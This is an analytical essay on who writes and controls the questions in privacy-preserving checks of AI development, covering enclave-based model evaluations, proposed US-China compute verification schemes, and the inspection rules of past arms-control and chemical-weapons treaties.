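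4. The researcher started the run. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and the enclave returned the result to her alone before shutting down.

The procedure would keep a model's weights from the institute and the test questions from Anthropic, but the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic test would need to protect the architecture too.

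The main published result was that writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, running the program and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so the participants spent nearly 27 minutes reaching agreement. The account doesn't include the model's score, though a score for GPT-2 on five rows of data would have been of little use for judging AI safety.

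Either organisation could refuse a run by withholding its approval or by not letting the other's server connect to its own. It had to refuse beforehand, because the described procedure had no step for it to review or redact the result. If the institute's researcher had started a test of a real Anthropic model, Anthropic could have rejected her question but not suppressed an embarrassing answer. Under the embedded agreements, by contrast, the company can ask for redactions after it knows what the evaluators found.

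Trask and colleagues want to shorten the half-hour agreement step. Participants suggested a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser, which could spare reviewers a lot of technical detail about the hardware. Shortening the review of the evaluation code and policies would be riskier, because those contain the disclosure rule and the review is the only chance to object to it.

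One advocate, Harack (2026), writes in *AI Verification* that the pilot's approach "could be applied at scale today". But the pilot's own account leaves scale for future work, partly because large groups of chips might leak secrets through the timing of their communications. OpenMined's later *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the 2024 pilot used public assets and missed the "central milestone" of protecting both sides' actual secrets.

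OpenMined says a 2026 test reached that milestone. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each evaluated Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside enclaves on Google's cloud. They used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and from the Singapore institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Google DeepMind still had to agree to take part, and offered one of its smaller models. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

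### How private are these checks?

| Check | Who wrote the question | Who sees the answer | Who can change the question | What protects the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Parliament and Council; the Commission for counting rules | The Commission; the public sees a list of models | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects; the Commission alone for counting rules | Confidentiality rules |
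| California's SB 53 | The legislature; each company for its own framework | The public; state officials for some reports | The legislature; each company for its own framework | Redactions |
| UK and US institute tests | The institutes | The institutes and the developer | The institutes, though a developer can withhold its model | Voluntary agreements |
| White House accord audit | The signatories; each company defines its own controls | The company's board committee | The signatories | Each company's contract with its auditor |
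| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic grants | METR and Anthropic; the public after redactions | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Contract and redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement | Transluce, OpenAI and its board committee; the public after redactions | Transluce and OpenAI, by agreement | Contract and redactions |
| 2024 enclave pilot | A researcher from either side | That researcher | Both sides, by signing new code | Secure enclave, with stand-in data |
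| 2026 Gemini test | The evaluators and MLCommons | The evaluators | The evaluators, with Google DeepMind's agreement to run the test | Secure enclave, with real data |

Only the two enclave tests count as privacy-preserving in the strict sense, and only the 2026 test protected real secrets. In the other checks, officials or evaluators read at least some of the private material, and law or contract limits what they may repeat. METR's staff at Anthropic learn far more than any single f(x) would reveal, so that arrangement mostly keeps information private from the public rather than from METR.

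Evaluators who read the material and interview employees can follow up on unexpected problems, if their agreement allows, while an enclave runs only the code that both sides have signed. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx on interviews with employees: "They tell you what you're missing." Replacing embedded evaluators with enclave tests would reveal less to the evaluators, but it would also make it more important to think of the right questions beforehand.

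## Who would set the rules under proposed AI verification agreements?

The United States and China have no agreement that lets them check each other's AI work, but researchers have published several designs for one since 2025. Most of the designers explain in detail how to check compliance with a rule without exposing secrets, but they have written much less about who would draft the rule or how anyone could change it later.

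### Machinery that fits any rule

Baker and colleagues deliberately keep checking compliance separate from the rules themselves. Their framework covers computing jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It has six layers, each meant to give its own evidence of compliance. Security features inside the chips would log what the chips do, network taps would intercept data passing between them, and sensors would measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three layers, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

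The technical layers of a verification system can support almost any rule, because the hard part is always establishing which models, data and code a developer used. After that, the verifier can run whatever tests it wants. States could therefore start building the system before they agree on the rules, but it would work equally well for a rule that one powerful state dictated.

In one example of such an agreement, states would test every new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results were "deemed to indicate unmanageable risk", the developer would have to reduce the risk before releasing the model widely. The test produces a score, so some person or body would have to decide which scores indicate unmanageable risk.

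The human layers of verification can reveal things that no rule-setter chose to look for. An engineer in an interview may mention something that nobody asked about, and an intelligence agency picks its own targets. Baker and colleagues want narrow limits on what whistleblowers may report, but no treaty could fully specify what a spy may look for. The layers that depend least on a rule-setter therefore also protect secrets least. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power. One of their guardrails is to check only very large computing jobs, but a later rule-setter could lower that size threshold.

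Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that states will eventually want checks on even secret military and intelligence uses of AI. They conclude that nobody can yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. In one scheme, states would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in their data centres and set up a jointly verified data centre to run private computations.

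Whoever chose the programs for that joint data centre would set the rules for what it disclosed. Harack and colleagues treat the surrounding arrangements as political options, including where the crucial hardware should be located, how certain a verifier must be, whether people need to take part in the checks, and whether an international institution is desirable. Their best practices include open infrastructure with secret test content, but a state could not object to what a test measured if it could not read the test. They discuss the "who watches the watchers?" problem in privacy-preserving evaluations in a separate appendix.

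### Rules in a treaty or rules in a chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say more about who would set the rules. They compare two kinds of agreement that could use a proposed "guarantee processor", a secure component added to AI chips that can prove what a chip has done and restrict what it does next.

In a verification-based agreement, states negotiate norms and use the chips to prove to one another that they are complying. The chips do not enforce the norms, but a state that breaks them or stops proving compliance can expect the others to retaliate, perhaps by abandoning the norms too. The user of a chip always knows what the chip is proving and can refuse a request. The rules are not built into the hardware, so states would change them by negotiating, and a state that disliked the result could leave.

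In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules automatically. For example, a chip might block any training run above a certain size unless the model passed specified safety checks. The chips would accept new rules only with cryptographic signatures from all or a large fraction of the participants, so no state could rewrite the rules alone or suddenly drop out. Aarne and Petrie expect the signatories to be major states or blocs. Smaller states might share one signature, and a large multinational company might have enough leverage to bargain for a vote. Those without a signature would still be subject to the rules.

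Aarne and Petrie recognise that governments that control such a system could abuse it. They would limit its use to genuine threats to international security and write protections into national law. They are less worried about verification-based agreements, because a user can always refuse to prove something. The option to refuse offers less protection to a company whose own government demands the proof, or to a state that would face retaliation for refusing.

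They also think the verification-based kind would probably be more stable. Under a ruleset, each state could veto updates to protect itself from bad rules. But a state that found a flaw freeing its own chips from the rules could also use its veto to block any update, leaving its rivals bound by restrictions it no longer obeyed.

A simple model supports their view that states might stay in an agreement. Each side gets a payoff of 1 while both comply, W if it wins an unrestricted AI race, and 0 if it loses the race or the race ends in catastrophe. If d is the chance of catastrophe in a race, and p is the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe, cheating does not pay as long as

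W(1 − d)p < 1.

The model gives both sides the same payoff for complying, whatever the rules are. With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds if p is below about 0.74. If an unfair rule cut one side's payoff for complying to 0.9, that side would gain from cheating whenever p was above about 0.67. An unfair rule could therefore weaken an agreement even if verification worked perfectly, which gives a stronger state some reason to let a weaker one help write the rules.

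### What rivals would want to know

Two states with equal power over the rules might still want different questions asked. Aarne and Petrie distinguish guarantees about the balance of power from guarantees about sovereignty.

A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise that no state will get too far ahead in AI. To keep it, states might cap the size of training runs, share access to leading models, or let each bloc disable much of the others' computing power. To check a cap, an inspector would mainly need to know how much computing the other side did.

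Under a sovereignty guarantee, a state promises only that its AI work will not threaten other countries' security, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leading state would give up less because it could keep its lead, but checking the guarantee might reveal far more. Aarne and Petrie think that ruling out unforeseen weapons could eventually require monitoring a country's entire research system. States could instead promise not to deploy offensive weapons, but they would have to agree on what counts as offensive, and a strike on an enemy's missiles before launch could be seen as either attack or defence.

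Leading states would much prefer sovereignty guarantees, while those falling behind might want a balance of power. Lagging states would lose bargaining power as the gap grew, so Aarne and Petrie suggest they may press their case early. The questions inspectors could ask would therefore depend partly on how close the race was when negotiations began.

### Banning research that defeats the checks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The coalition would cap the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than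 people) or that endangers verification of the agreement.

The ban on research that endangers verifiability is meant to preserve the agreement, which rivals would soon abandon if they could no longer check it. But it gives unusual power to whoever designs the checks, because the choice of method would help decide which research is legal. If inspectors detect large training runs by tracking chips, a method for training the same model with far fewer chips could become illegal. If they watch a small number of large data centres, a way to spread training over thousands of small ones might be banned instead.

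An operation cap also needs definitions, as the 20,000-chip cluster showed, but a program can apply them once people have agreed on them. Research is harder to sort this way because someone has to read a proposal and judge where it might lead, which could require seeing the researchers' unpublished ideas.

### Through the information gate

Most MIRI proposals would need a way to check computing inside a rival's data centres. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sketches a method that could mostly use existing hardware. Confidential data would never leave the data centre, and the verifier would receive only information both sides had agreed to release.

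1. A network tap, a small device on the cable connecting a group of AI servers to the outside, receives a copy of the traffic. It computes hashes, fingerprints like those used in commitments, and sends only these to the verifier. The prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
2. The prover keeps the original traffic, along with a record of which model and settings it claims to have used.
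3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. There are at least three, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
4. Each computer confirms that the data matches the hashes, then re-executes the job by running the declared model again on the same input. If the prover secretly used a different model, the output should not match.
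5. Each computer runs screening software to decide whether the job obeyed the rules. The software might check that the model is on an approved list and that nobody used it for a banned purpose.
6. At the information gate, the computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result leaves through a relay that strips out any signals hidden in the light or its timing, and both sides receive a copy. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

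If there is no problem, the result might contain only the hashes the verifier chose; otherwise, it might identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

Random sampling reduces the number of jobs that need checking. If one job in a hundred broke the rules, a random sample of 300 would include at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The violation would be caught only if the screening software recognised it. Cankaya does not prescribe the software or its criteria, and acknowledges that deciding which models to approve and which uses to forbid requires judgement.

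The system is meant to accommodate many possible criteria. Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to identify every individual job, so that inspectors could in principle screen for any governance objective. He also wants inspectors to be able to change the screening program without new hardware. They could even run new software on old records, which would deter cheating because cheaters would have to guess what future inspectors might look for.

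It also means that the question could change after the prover had recorded the data, while the answer kept its agreed form. A "pass" or "fail" on whether a model was on the approved list could become one on whether its users had discussed a forbidden subject. The same gate would let both answers through. Cankaya notes that simple, secure hardware could check that both sides had signed a program before using it. If an agreement required this, the prover could block an abusive question, but also a better test for cheating.

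A mismatch might result from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya says the parties must agree on a procedure for "escalating levels of disclosure and investigation". Inspectors would probably learn much more from an investigation than from a routine check, so whoever decides that a mismatch is suspicious would also decide when the prover must reveal more. Cankaya calls the meaning of "investigation" a partly political question and leaves it out of scope.

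### Plan A's public record

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead proposes publishing most AI research. In its Plan A scenario, which the project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, divides the information in research data centres among three databases. An opaque database holds model weights, some training data and other material that no person may view directly. A transparent internal database holds everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning. Anyone can request material from the internal database, and a public database receives a copy of whatever leaves the data centre. To make stealing the weights harder, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, and auctions that capacity.

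Plan A would spread the power to ask questions more widely than the other proposals. An outside scientist could examine the evidence for a model's safety without an invitation from the company or the government. The highest bidders would get their answers first, but everyone could read them. The AI Futures Project argues that under present levels of secrecy, a few officials would have to rely on experts from the companies they regulate. It accepts that secret projects could copy published methods, and very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with about 14% under the most closed version that still allows new training runs.

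The project also describes a middle option, in which researchers work inside a secure boundary alongside American and Chinese auditors. Model weights could leave for the data centres that serve users. Researchers could leave too, and the project expects most leaks of methods to happen that way. The auditors could release reports only in a form both sides had approved, and the two governments could redact them, so the governments would decide what the public officially learned about the research. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic are in much the same position.

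Even with full publication, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which algorithms to ban. Someone would also have to decide what belongs in the opaque database and sort uses of AI into risk tiers. For example, AI systems doing research relevant to engineered pandemics would have to keep logs, while lower-risk uses of models behind the frontier could leave no record. The public could criticise these classifications with unusually good evidence, but publication alone would not give it a vote on them.

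### Two off switches

Scott Alexander, a blogger who defends Plan A, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that chips in data centres would eventually carry cryptographic software allowing either China or the United States to halt the chips' work at any time. The AI Futures Project calls the intended standoff "mutually assured compute destruction".

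The power to shut down a rival's data centres does not by itself let a government write the verification questions, but the government can demand a change in the rules in exchange for leaving the data centres running. Aarne and Petrie similarly see mutual vetoes as leverage that states falling behind could use to slow the leaders or obtain their technology. Third countries would have no halt power of their own, and would depend on the restraint of both governments if the software were installed on their chips too.

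Advocates call this deal "trustless" because neither side could cheat unnoticed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that both sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the classification rules, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He adds that monitoring cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and relative power change. His objection applies to the other proposals too, since even a perfectly reliable check would not be acceptable to a state that objects to the rule being checked.

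### Panopticon or paperwork?

Several critics of Plan A called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", after a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate. Alexander replies that the chip rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax already do. A leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so the rules would not cover an ordinary phone or laptop. He expects the rules to make the AI chip industry one of the more annoying to work in but to have little effect on freedom elsewhere.

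That account of the initial rules is convincing because there are few chip factories, large companies own them, and governments can inspect them without watching the public. But people who fear a panopticon often worry about how the rules will change.

Alexander addresses one possible expansion, to consumer devices. Plan A estimates that training a single frontier model on them would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret today. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, governments might cap and trade consumer chips or require designs that cannot train AI. Alexander stresses that owners would still not need a licence. Aarne and Petrie are stricter and would keep enforcement features off personal communication devices. A phone that cannot train a model is much less intrusive than one that reports on its owner, but governments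 would decide whether to impose the limit based on a production forecast and a threshold that they could revise.

Controls like those on medicines could still expand in other ways. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so extending the controls to another medicine would add its buyers to the database. Plan A's list of high-risk uses could grow in the same way. Adding a subject to the list would mean logging AI use that previously went unrecorded, without any new chip or factory inspections. The plan would also ban new open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware, so users who disliked the logging would have fewer alternatives. Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom".

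Alexander acknowledges that enforcement can spread, as the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. He considers Xanax the better comparison, which is reasonable while the rules apply mainly to factories and data centres. The AI Futures Project expects publication to help courts oversee AI development, and that could expose an abusive expansion of enforcement. Reversing such an expansion would be harder than in ordinary industrial regulation, because a court or legislature in one country might take that country out of the agreement but could not amend a rule that both governments had to accept.

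### Who would write the first draft?

Under most of these plans, officials or experts would meet later to set the rules. Cankaya suggests that leaders in AI research and governance hold summits once or twice a year to update their consensus on risks, evaluations and standards. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to approve a chip design, oversee production and decide which chips are relevant to AI. States would renegotiate the technical thresholds as chips improved. If either group's conclusions went straight into the screening software or the chips, its members would be setting rules for companies and users in every participating country.

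*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary ways to verify such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Drafters have the most freedom when they translate a goal into a claim. A goal such as keeping AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons could become a limit on training operations, a maximum score on a biology test or a restriction on who may use a model. Each version would reveal different facts and constrain different companies.

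Shih and colleagues leave the practical arrangements to further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its bilateral AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. That would be quicker than founding an international institution, but the US and Chinese delegations would write the first draft of the rules for everyone who joined later.

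## How did arms control treaties settle what inspectors may learn?

Baker and colleagues cite arms control as evidence that extreme shared dangers can lead even rival powers to cooperate. Arms control also offers a long record of rivals writing disclosure rules for each other. From 1987, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators settled how long an inspector could look at a warhead, from what distance, through what kind of cover and with which instruments. Their last treaty was detailed enough to mention flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Nukes Without Limits*.

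### At the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. One of them, the Soviet SS-20, came from a plant at Votkinsk in Russia. The same plant assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed, and the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister. The Americans wanted to be sure that no canister held an SS-20, and the Soviets had good reason not to let them study a new intercontinental missile.

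Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, where what they could learn depended on what came through the gate. The Americans were stationed at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

1. The inspected side declared any shipment large and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, but had no right to look further into one that was too small or too light.
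3. If a large vehicle supposedly carried no missile, the inspected side had to show that any big container inside it did not hide one.
4. If the vehicle did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could look inside an open canister.

Inspectors therefore learned little more than the size and weight of ordinary traffic, and they could use the most revealing check only up to a fixed number of times a year, a limit much like the query budget in Drexler's design.

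The two sides had equal rights but used them differently. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that fed each vehicle's dimensions into a computer, while the Soviets at Magna had four cameras and a long striped pole.

### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans also brought CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage inside its closed canister. The treaty gave them the right to make such images but left the details open. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the two governments settled those details in a Memorandum of Agreement signed on 21 December 1989, which covered CargoScan's installation and nearly every other aspect of monitoring at the gates.

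Despite the memorandum, a dispute arose in late February 1990, after the machine had been installed and tested. Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the system and its procedures.

On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile reached the gate, and the Soviets would not move it into the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound, where Americans would watch it constantly, while officials in the two capitals considered the problem. On 9 March, the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson objected and asked them to open the canister, as the treaty entitled him to do, and they did. Two more railcars carrying missiles left that day after a manual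 inspection but no X-ray.

James Baker, then the US secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times (1990) called the dispute narrow and technical, but reported that the protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint about the treaty until then. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without making the machine ineffective. By the end of March it was scanning railcars.

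The Soviets had agreed in the treaty to let the Americans make images of their missiles, but the two sides were arguing about how the Americans would do it and what would happen to the recordings. Storing the tapes may have mattered because analysts could search the images later for details other than length and diameter. An inspector who looks into an open canister takes away only measurements and a memory. That could explain why the Soviets opened a canister the same day they refused a scan, although the history does not give their reasons.

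### One warhead or three

The Soviets planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, so the Americans feared that a canister for the permitted SS-25 might hide a banned SS-20 in the field. American negotiators argued that the only feature distinguishing the two missiles was the number of warheads, one on an SS-25 and three on an SS-20. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and the Soviets agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of a closed canister.

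The inspectors needed something to compare their readings with. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a special American team recorded the neutrons from SS-20s at one base and SS-25s at another in the summer of 1989, and the Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. At later inspections, a missile counted as permitted if its readings were within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. Whatever the readings showed, the Americans could also choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open.

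The tolerance could be as loose as 50% because the test only had to tell one warhead from three. A much stricter limit would probably have caused more false alarms, each of which would have exposed a permitted missile to view. The random opening gave the inspectors some protection if the benchmark was poor or someone had tampered with the neutrons.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty also limited each side to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that. Each side could therefore make at most 185, and both used all 60 available in the first three years.

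### Counting under covers

START, signed in 1991, and its successor, New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors needed to count the warheads on a missile, but a warhead's shape can reveal something about its design.

The New START *Annex on Inspection Activities* sets out how inspectors count the warheads on a deployed missile. Inspectors choose the missile, and the inspected side prepares its front section, which holds the warheads, out of their sight. If the preparation takes place in a closed room, the inspectors first check that the room contains no other warheads, then watch or seal the exits. The inspected side may cover each warhead as long as the inspectors can still count them. Each inspector then has up to 15 minutes to view the front section from a spot the escort chooses, no more than five metres away. Afterwards, the inspectors may check the room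 again in case someone has taken a warhead off the missile.

The inspectors learn whether the number of warheads matches the declared number, and little else. In the terms used earlier, the private data is the missile's front section and f counts the covered objects.

A cover that hides a warhead's shape might also hide an extra warhead, so the negotiators had to write rules for the covers. Inspectors may measure a hard cover before it goes onto the missile, but may see only the general shape of a soft one. Under START, the Americans obtained further checks on the covers for SS-25 warheads. A treaty document published by the U.S. Department of Defense describes these checks as measurements and seals meant to confirm that a cover sat in the same position as in an earlier demonstration.

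The Russians obtained a similar check on American covers. New START created a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which recorded its decisions in numbered agreements. Agreement Number 5, signed in February 2014, deals with the covers on the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile. American staff measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor twice, and the Russian inspectors read the results and work out the average. The average must be 23 centimetres for one type of cover or 24 for the other, give or take three. The agreement refers to an American demonstration in February 2005, so these terms took nine years to reach.

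### Who holds the detector

New START limited what inspectors could measure with radiation detectors. Some missiles carry objects that are not warheads, such as decoys, and the inspected side had to convince inspectors that these were not nuclear. If it chose to do so with a neutron detector, the inspectors selected the point to measure, but an escort positioned the detector and took the readings.

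The annex defines "non-nuclear" with a formula. The escort takes two readings of the background radiation, at least 50 metres from the missile, and averages them to get B. The object passes if the average of two readings taken beside it is no higher than

B + 4√B,

rounded up to a whole number. If B is 100, the limit is 140. An object that reads 135 "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object", while for one that reads 145, the inspectors simply record that it exceeded the limit.

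The 4√B allows for chance. Neutrons arrive at random, so a count of about B typically varies by about √B even if nothing changes. Averaging two readings reduces the variation to √(B/2). The background average varies by the same amount, so the difference between the two averages typically varies by √B. A harmless object would therefore fail only if it measured four standard deviations above the background, which would happen about once in 30,000 tests. With a threshold this high, a weak source adding 30 counts to a background of 100 would usually pass. The negotiators could have chosen 2√B, which would have caught more weak sources but also failed far more harmless objects.

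The treaties also limited what a detector could measure. In Agreement Number 7, signed in April 2017, the Bilateral Consultative Commission ruled that if the inspecting side's detector turned out to measure anything except neutrons, both sides would treat it as inoperable and it would have to leave the country. Such a detector might work perfectly, but it could give inspectors information that the treaty did not allow them to have. Gamma rays in particular can reveal much more than neutrons about the materials in a warhead.

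Each side had to worry about the other's equipment. The inspected side could partly dismantle a foreign detector before use, and could impound any item it believed could do something unconnected with the inspection. The inspected side also supplied the satellite receivers that confirmed the location of a missile silo, and chose the navigation system. The inspectors could therefore test the receivers first at two agreed places, one chosen by the escort and one by an inspector, and seal them in a case for the journey. The readings had to match the known coordinates to within 12 seconds of arc, or about 370 metres from north to south.

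### A commission with two votes

The Bilateral Consultative Commission consisted of an American and a Russian delegation, and both had to consent to any agreement. Most of the inspection rules were in the treaty's protocol and annexes. The delegations could change these, but not in ways that affected either side's "substantive rights or obligations", according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's 2010 fact sheet *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)*. An amendment that did so would have needed US Senate approval.

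This division resembles the one in the European Union, where legislators can block a change to the compute threshold but the Commission can revise the counting rules alone. Under New START, neither government could change even a technical rule by itself, but no outside judge decided which changes were technical. If both delegations had agreed to treat an important change as technical, the Senate might not have had a vote on it. The treaty commission's discussions were confidential unless both sides agreed to release them, although its written agreements were normally public.

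Equal votes let each side block changes it did not want, but they did not settle every dispute. START had a similar commission, and The Moscow Times (2010) reported that it had not resolved several long-standing compliance disputes when that treaty expired. The State Department still concluded that Russia had stayed within the treaty's central limits throughout. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said that the two sides had dropped the remaining disputes.

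A joint commission also could not keep a government in a treaty. Russian violations led the first Trump administration to end the INF Treaty. Under New START, each country could make up to 18 inspection visits a year, but the visits stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and President Putin halted access in 2023. The treaty's one permitted extension ran out in February 2026. In September 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but apparently did not reply before the deadline.

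On the day New START expired, Trump called for a new treaty, and the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) wrote in June that the United States still appeared to be observing New START's limits. But neither government can now send inspectors to count the other's covered warheads.

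### Inspecting a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer parallel to AI oversight in one respect, because its inspectors enter private factories as well as government sites. It also has more than 190 member states, too many for each to have a veto over every inspection.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 votes) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Under New START, by contrast, a proposed change failed unless both sides agreed. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the council's voting rule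 would work in a real dispute.

The inspected state can still influence what the inspectors see. If it objects to the boundary they request around the site, it can propose another that encloses the whole requested area. If negotiations don't produce an agreement by the deadline, the state's proposed boundary becomes final. Inside it, the rules of "managed access" let the state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns another way.

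An instrument that can identify a nerve agent in a sample can also identify the ingredients of a company's unreleased product. Inspectors can therefore run the analysis in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares the sample with a database of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The Executive Council approves the entries in the database. This method keeps a firm's other chemicals secret, but it also misses any illegal chemical that isn't in the database.

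Member states can also change the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which list the chemicals that states must declare and allow inspectors to check. Novichok nerve agents were not listed in March 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Using any poison as a weapon was already illegal, but routine inspections did not cover Novichoks. In November 2019, the member states agreed by consensus to add them, accepting one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. This was the first addition to the schedules, and it took effect in 2020.

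Such technical changes become binding on all members of the convention if the Executive Council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. National parliaments do not have to ratify them. If a member objects, the matter goes to a conference of all the members. This procedure let the members correct a serious gap in about 20 months. A company that handled a newly listed chemical had to follow the new rules whether or not it had been consulted.

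### Red light, green light

New START inspectors counted warheads on missiles. Checking that an object is a warhead, for instance before a state dismantles it, is harder because a direct measurement would reveal how the warhead works. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to place material from dismantled weapons under international inspection.

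Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. The detector and its computer sit inside a sealed enclosure. The three parties agreed on attributes for the computer to test, including whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. A green light on the mass test would confirm that the minimum was exceeded without revealing the actual mass.

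The choice of attributes limits what the green light can prove. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would pass all three tests without ever having been part of a warhead. The box is also hard to trust. The warhead's owner worries that it might leak secrets, while the inspector worries that it might show green for anything, so each would like to be the last to examine it. The three parties developed prototypes but never put the system into use.

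In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a protocol that avoids measuring the secret. It compares a warhead with a reference object by sending neutrons through each and counting how many reach a set of detectors.

1. The warhead's owner secretly works out the count r that the reference object would produce in each detector. Before the test, it loads the detector with M − r counts, where M is a number both sides know.
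2. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with the reference object and which to use with the warhead under inspection.
3. The neutrons passing through the warhead add a further count t to each detector, which then shows M − r + t.
4. If the warhead matches the reference object, t equals r and every detector shows M, apart from random variation. The inspector already knew M, so the reading reveals nothing about the design.

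If the owner submitted a fake, it could try to hide the difference by preparing a second set of detectors that would show M for the fake. But the inspector might use that set with the genuine reference object, which would give the wrong readings. The owner has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, and about one chance in a thousand of escaping it in ten.

The protocol proves only that two objects match, so if the reference object is a fake, a matching fake passes every round. The two sides therefore have to agree on the reference in some other way, perhaps by letting the inspector pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to fill its working missiles with fakes. The American team that measured SS-25s at an operating base in 1989 used a rougher version of this method. Cryptography cannot show that the reference is genuine, just as a proof about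 an AI model's test score cannot show that the test was good.

### What kept the rules in place

Reciprocity did much to keep these rules reasonable, because each government knew it would be both inspector and inspected. An American official who wanted a more revealing detector had to consider what a Russian inspector would learn by using one at an American base. An official who wanted thicker covers had to consider that Russian warheads could be hidden under them too.

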